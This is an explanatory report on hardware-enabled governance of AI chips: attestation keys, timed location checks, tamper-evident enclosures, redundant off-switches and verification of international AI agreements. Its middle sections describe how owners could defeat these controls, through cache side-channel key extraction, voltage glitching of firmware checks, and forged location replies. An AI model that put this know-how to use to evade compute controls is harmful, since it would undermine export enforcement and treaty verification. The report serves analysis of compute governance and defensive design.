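An attestation proves only that whoever signed it had the private key. If an owner copies the key out of a chip, an ordinary computer can sign any report the owner likes, and the verifier will see a valid signature. The computer could report that the chip is idle while the chip itself, cut off from the verifier, trains a model. Giving every chip its own key limits the damage, since the owner would have to repeat the theft for each chip.

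One way to steal a key is through a side channel. Bao studied leaks from a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Common software for the AES cipher looks up values in tables, and the position of each first-round lookup depends on the secret key. For byte *i* of the message *p* and the key *k*, the position is

*x<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* ⊕ *k<sub>i</sub>*

The attacker fills the cache with their own data, lets the cipher encrypt a known message, and then times how long each part of their data takes to reload. A slow reload means the cipher pushed that data out, which shows roughly where in the table it read. The attacker knows *p<sub>i</sub>*, so the position reveals part of *k<sub>i</sub>*. In Bao's simulation, each block of the cache held 16 table entries, so the attack revealed the top four of a key byte's eight bits. Recovering those four bits of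 the first byte took 300 encryptions.

Bao tested whether stacking the cache on top of the processor would help against timing attacks, since shorter wires reduce the timing differences. He scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the attacker's measurements tracked what the cipher had done. Stacking alone lowered the score only from 0.87 to 0.86. The score fell to 0.02 when he also made the cache discard data at random and gave parts of it different access times. An attack that timed whole encryptions was harder to suppress. Its score started much lower but fell by only about two thirds. With all the dissertation's defenses combined, the stacked processor was still 6% faster than an ordinary flat one.

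Attestations use digital signatures, not AES, but signing can leak a key in the same way. Bao cites other researchers who used cache timing to recover a signing key of the type used in Bitcoin after observing 25 signatures. A chip that signed a report every hour would produce that many in about a day.

A designer could block these attacks by doing the signing in a separate module that shares no cache with the owner's programs. Bao's attacker can only run software without special privileges, but an owner with a laboratory can also measure the chip's power use and radio emissions or cut it open, so a separate module would not be enough. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the equipment for imaging and editing chips is getting cheaper, and that machine learning has helped side-channel attacks beat established defenses. The University of Maryland's *Hardware Security* adds that AI-based attacks can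 learn from only a few measurements.

Some attacks do not need the key. Many devices check the manufacturer's signature on their firmware before starting up. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker can replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage at the moment of the check. On a device without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass. A license check also depends on verifying a signature, so an owner might use the same method to make a chip accept a forged license.

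O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test existing security components against attackers like these. Maryland has experience with such testing. Its researchers and their partners received $4.96 million to assess protections from DARPA's AISS program, according to the University of Maryland's *Srivastava, Ankur*. Srivastava and Qu also joined the Defense Department's SHIP project to study attacks on prototype chiplets, the small dies that go into packages like those described above.

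### Sealing the chip

If a determined owner can extract keys from an exposed chip, the obvious defense is to block physical access to it. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures around a single device, a server or a whole rack. A fine electrical mesh could detect someone cutting through the enclosure wall. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect.

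A circuit can also measure the tiny manufacturing differences that make each enclosure unique and turn them into a cryptographic key that encrypts the secrets inside. Drilling a hole would change the measurements, so the circuit could no longer produce the key. Once the chip is running and the key is in memory, the same circuit can switch to monitoring for intrusion and erase the key if it detects any.

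Some commercial security modules already erase their keys when they detect tampering. For an AI chip, O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the chip needs in order to start. They also list more drastic options, such as blowing internal fuses, releasing acid onto the silicon, or igniting a thin layer of reactive particles on the die.

The need for these protections depends on whether a chip's owner is reporting past use or making a promise about future use. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for reports about past use, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. For a promise about future use, the enclosure must also disable the chip before the owner can get around the controls, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break the seal.

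Enclosures might be available sooner than new circuitry. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in checks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development, starting from when the manufacturer begins work. They hope that parties other than the manufacturer could fit enclosures to existing chips.

Heat is only one of the practical problems with an enclosure. The enclosure also keeps out technicians, who need access because chips in large clusters regularly fail and need replacing. False alarms become much more expensive when the response is permanent. Erasing a key would be less drastic if the manufacturer could install a new one, but then the procedure for installing keys would need protection too.

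Another weakness is that a mesh or radio sensor does not work without power. An owner could unplug the chip before opening it, or a thief could attack it during shipping. O'Gara and colleagues suggest backup batteries or a continuous power supply, even in transit. A key derived from the enclosure avoids this problem, because damage done while the power is off still prevents the circuit from producing the key later. But this protects only what the key encrypts. It would not stop an owner who just wants the computing power unless the chip needed those secrets to run.

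## The attackers that export controls and international verification would face

Whether a chip's owner would copy a key or break a seal depends on what it would gain and what would happen if someone noticed. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little reason to cheat. An example is a cloud company that wants to prove its chips are where it said they would be. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner would cheat if it expected to get away with it. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner will attack the mechanism even if others find out.

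Governments might use these mechanisms to enforce export controls or to verify an agreement between rival states. In either case, they could face both attackers who try to hide and attackers who don't.

| Attacker | Setting | Whose side the chip's makers are on | What the attacker gains | Does getting caught matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller of controlled chips | Covertly adversarial | The verifier's | Profit on each chip | Yes, it could lose its supply or face prosecution |
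| End user of smuggled chips | Openly adversarial | The verifier's | Computing power it cannot buy legally | Very little, once it has the chips |
| State cheating on an agreement | Covertly adversarial | Possibly the attacker's | A lead over rivals that keep to the limits | Yes, rivals could retaliate or drop their own limits |
| State abandoning an agreement | Openly adversarial | Possibly the attacker's | The same lead, without the need to hide | Only if rivals can respond in time |

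### Smugglers and their customers

In export control, the US government can broadly trust Nvidia and TSMC to build what they say they are building, which removes most of the worry about Trojans. The opponents are people who hold finished chips. A reseller that secretly passes chips on to China has to appear compliant because it wants more chips next year, but its customer doesn't. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell controlled Nvidia H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

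A location check puts pressure mainly on the reseller, because Nvidia knows which customer to ask if a chip stops responding. The user in Shenzhen can leave the chip disconnected from the verifier and keep using it, unless the chip also requires authorization to run.

### What a timed reply proves

The 1,500-kilometer limit for a ten-millisecond reply assumes light in a vacuum. Most internet traffic goes through glass fiber, where light covers only about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so over fiber the same reply puts the device within

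200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers

Suppose the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber, and a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is not in Shenzhen. A cautious verifier would still calculate the minimum time using the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio links are faster than fiber. A reply in 30 milliseconds is inconclusive, since it could come from Shenzhen or from a chip in Singapore with a slow connection. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem nearer than it is because no signal travels faster than light.

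This method locates the device that signed the reply, which may not be the chip if someone has copied the chip's private key. Adding servers will not help, because they will all locate the same device.

Location verification has limited precision even when nobody cheats. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back over fiber, so a single server could confirm a location that precisely only if it were nearby and the connection added almost no delay. Each millisecond of extra delay adds 100 kilometers to the radius. A precision of 20 miles is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not one data center from its neighbor.

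A Chinese company might also rent the chips over the internet and leave them where they are, so every location check would pass. It would need only a cloud provider that asked few questions, or a front company to sign the contract. The US Commerce Department responded in November 2026 with rules on remote access, which require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

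### Attacks that spread

A smuggler who has to extract a key from every chip faces a very different bill from one who finds a flaw that works on all of them. Let *F* be the one-time cost of developing an attack, *c* the cost of carrying it out on one chip, and *N* the number of chips. The cost per chip is

*F*/*N* + *c*

Some made-up figures show the difference between an attack that must be repeated on every chip and one that can be reused. If extracting a key costs $20,000 a chip and the smuggler makes $10,000 on each, the smuggler loses money however many chips are sold. If finding a firmware flaw costs $5 million and using it costs almost nothing, the attack costs about $50 a chip across 100,000 chips.

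Designers can push attackers toward the expensive kind of attack by giving each chip its own secrets. The activation scheme in the survey that Srivastava co-wrote instead uses one unlocking key for all the chips. Some of the most valuable secrets are kept outside the chips. Anyone who stole the key that a manufacturer uses to sign firmware, or the key that a license provider uses to sign permits, could produce files that every chip would accept.

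A state would tolerate a much higher *c* than a smuggler would, because it would compare the cost with the value of a training run it could not otherwise carry out, while a smuggler would compare it with a resale margin. The state would still need a laboratory that could process thousands of chips without ruining too many.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring some check on exported AI chips, though possibly not a demanding one. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He gave it on December 3, 2026, and had never signaled support for the bills before then, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).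 Congress had not yet passed the package.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the Commerce Department choose among periodic on-site audits, periodic certifications by an American company that controls the chips, timed pings through a trusted server, and any other method it approves. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also leaves the choice to Commerce, and any one method is enough. Commerce would have a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. It could therefore comply without any chip answering a timed ping.

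Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits could be predictable, and an operator who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason.

The bill's supporters stress that it would not let anyone switch chips off. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence. This answers a common objection, but it also means the customer in Shenzhen would keep a working chip. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises another objection, that location checks would make chips easier to hack. The strength of that objection depends on the method, because firmware that answers messages from outside gives hackers something to attack, while an audit adds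 no code to the chip.

People in the industry disagree, at least in public, about whether the checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have already demonstrated delay-based checks using H100s. Foster is probably right that the checks can be built, but building them is much easier than making them withstand an owner who wants them to fail.

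Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the license would have to be verified before the chip could connect. Unlike the Chip Security Act, it could affect the end user as well as the reseller.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, to run its free Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says it already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is small for the industry, since O'Gara and colleagues describe single data centers under construction that will hold hundreds of thousands.

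Nvidia did not say when the rule will start, which chips it covers, or what will happen to a company that refuses, according to Voltgrid News. The software relies on signed attestations that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100s on sale in Shenzhen. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites to check on shipped products, which does not depend on data from the chip.

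### Agreements between rival states

Under an agreement between rival states, the verifier can no longer assume that the chip's makers are on its side. If China agreed to limit its AI development, the United States might have to rely on reports from chips that Chinese companies had designed and made, and could fear that those chips reported too little. China would have to accept that its American chips were not being used to spy on it and could not be shut down remotely. Relations are already poor. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that Beijing had denounced the plan to add the three export-control bills to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains.

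A state with its own chip industry could have a cooperative designer or foundry build a meter that undercounts on command, so it would not need to break into finished chips. To find the change, the other side would have to examine chips the way Bao simulated and obtain a trustworthy design to compare them with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a scanned chip against its design files among the problems researchers still need to solve.

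The treaty case is easier in one respect, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement has something to lose if its rivals catch it cheating. Evidence of cheating can therefore be nearly as useful as prevention. In nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume that a country that refuses to cooperate with inspectors is hiding a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating refusal the same way for AI, or making refusal itself a violation. An agreement could extend this to broken seals, but it would have to allow for accidents and repairs, which might explain three broken seals in a cluster of 10,000 but would be unlikely to explain 500 in a week.

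If a state openly abandons the agreement, its rivals' ability to respond depends on how much warning they get. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers violations that involve thousands of AI chips working for several months. A state that broke every seal on the same day would still need those months to train a large model from scratch, and its rivals could use the time to respond. They would have far less time if the state only wanted to run a model it had already trained.

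### Separate devices or better chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that on-chip features could eventually give the clearest view of what an AI chip is doing. But its authors, mostly at RAND, think owners will probably be able to get around these features until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially. A flaw in finished silicon may also be impossible to repair, in which case the owner would have to replace the chips. That would be slow and expensive, and the side that benefited from the flaw would have little reason to hurry.

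Their alternative is to attach separate devices, some of which could be added to existing chips. One is a network tap, which copies the data passing between AI chips so that a trusted computer can compare it with the work the owner declared. Both states would vet the device, and replacing a faulty one would not require discarding the AI chip.

The other approach uses power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing a data center has done. The owner declares its jobs, and a small cluster that both states have secured reruns parts of them to see whether they produce the declared results. The declared jobs should add up to the estimated total.

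Any error in that total leaves room to cheat. In a data center with 100,000 chips, a 10% error could hide the work of 10,000. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second each, a plausible rate for an H100, those chips would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month, a tenth of the reporting threshold in the revoked US order. Rerunning jobs also has a margin of error, because the same calculation on a GPU can give slightly different results when the order of the additions changes. A checker has to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat could try to hide something within that tolerance.

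*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that owners will also be able to get around the separate devices until the research has advanced. The advantage of these devices is that the two states could build them together from the start, whereas they would have to accept an AI chip largely as its manufacturer made it.

Petrie and Aarne argue for connecting the AI chip more closely to whatever checks it. The dedicated processor in their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees can block forbidden work as well as report it. The parties can also change its rules after installation, which is important because nobody can predict which limits a treaty will need several years from now, and replacing the hardware would take years more.

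The two camps are closer than they sound, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts these guarantees as a kind of network tap. They mainly disagree over how tightly to attach the device to the chip. A loosely attached tap is easy to add and replace, but the owner may be able to route data around it. Attaching it tightly makes that harder but may require the manufacturer to redesign the hardware around the chip.

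In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025), James Petrie also proposes making the AI chip itself much harder to tamper with by scattering thousands of independent blocks across it, each of which would check a signed permit. A removal attack that forced a single signal would then achieve very little.

How much this helps depends on what each block controls. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks and an attacker can disable each of them with 99% reliability. If any surviving block can stop the whole chip, the attacker will succeed with about one chip in 23,000. If each block can stop only its own part, the attacker will regain the use of about 99% of the chip. Letting any block stop the whole chip is far more secure, but if one block in 100,000 failed by accident, about 1% of legitimate chips would stop working.

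Redundancy makes an attack much harder only if the attacker has to repeat it on every block. A stolen permit-signing key or a flaw in a shared design would defeat every block. Petrie suggests adding blocks of other designs, which would help against the shared flaw but not the stolen key. A hostile foundry could alter every block in the mask before making any chips. Redundant off-switches therefore suit export controls better than a treaty between states that distrust each other's foundries, because under export controls the foundry is on the verifier's side.

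A state could also avoid all of these devices by building a secret data center with chips that nobody else knew about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes finding such sites partly through people, using whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, none of which requires new hardware. To defeat them, a state would need everyone involved to keep quiet or lie convincingly. How hard that would be depends on how many people the project needs and how loyal they are, and the authors do not claim to know.
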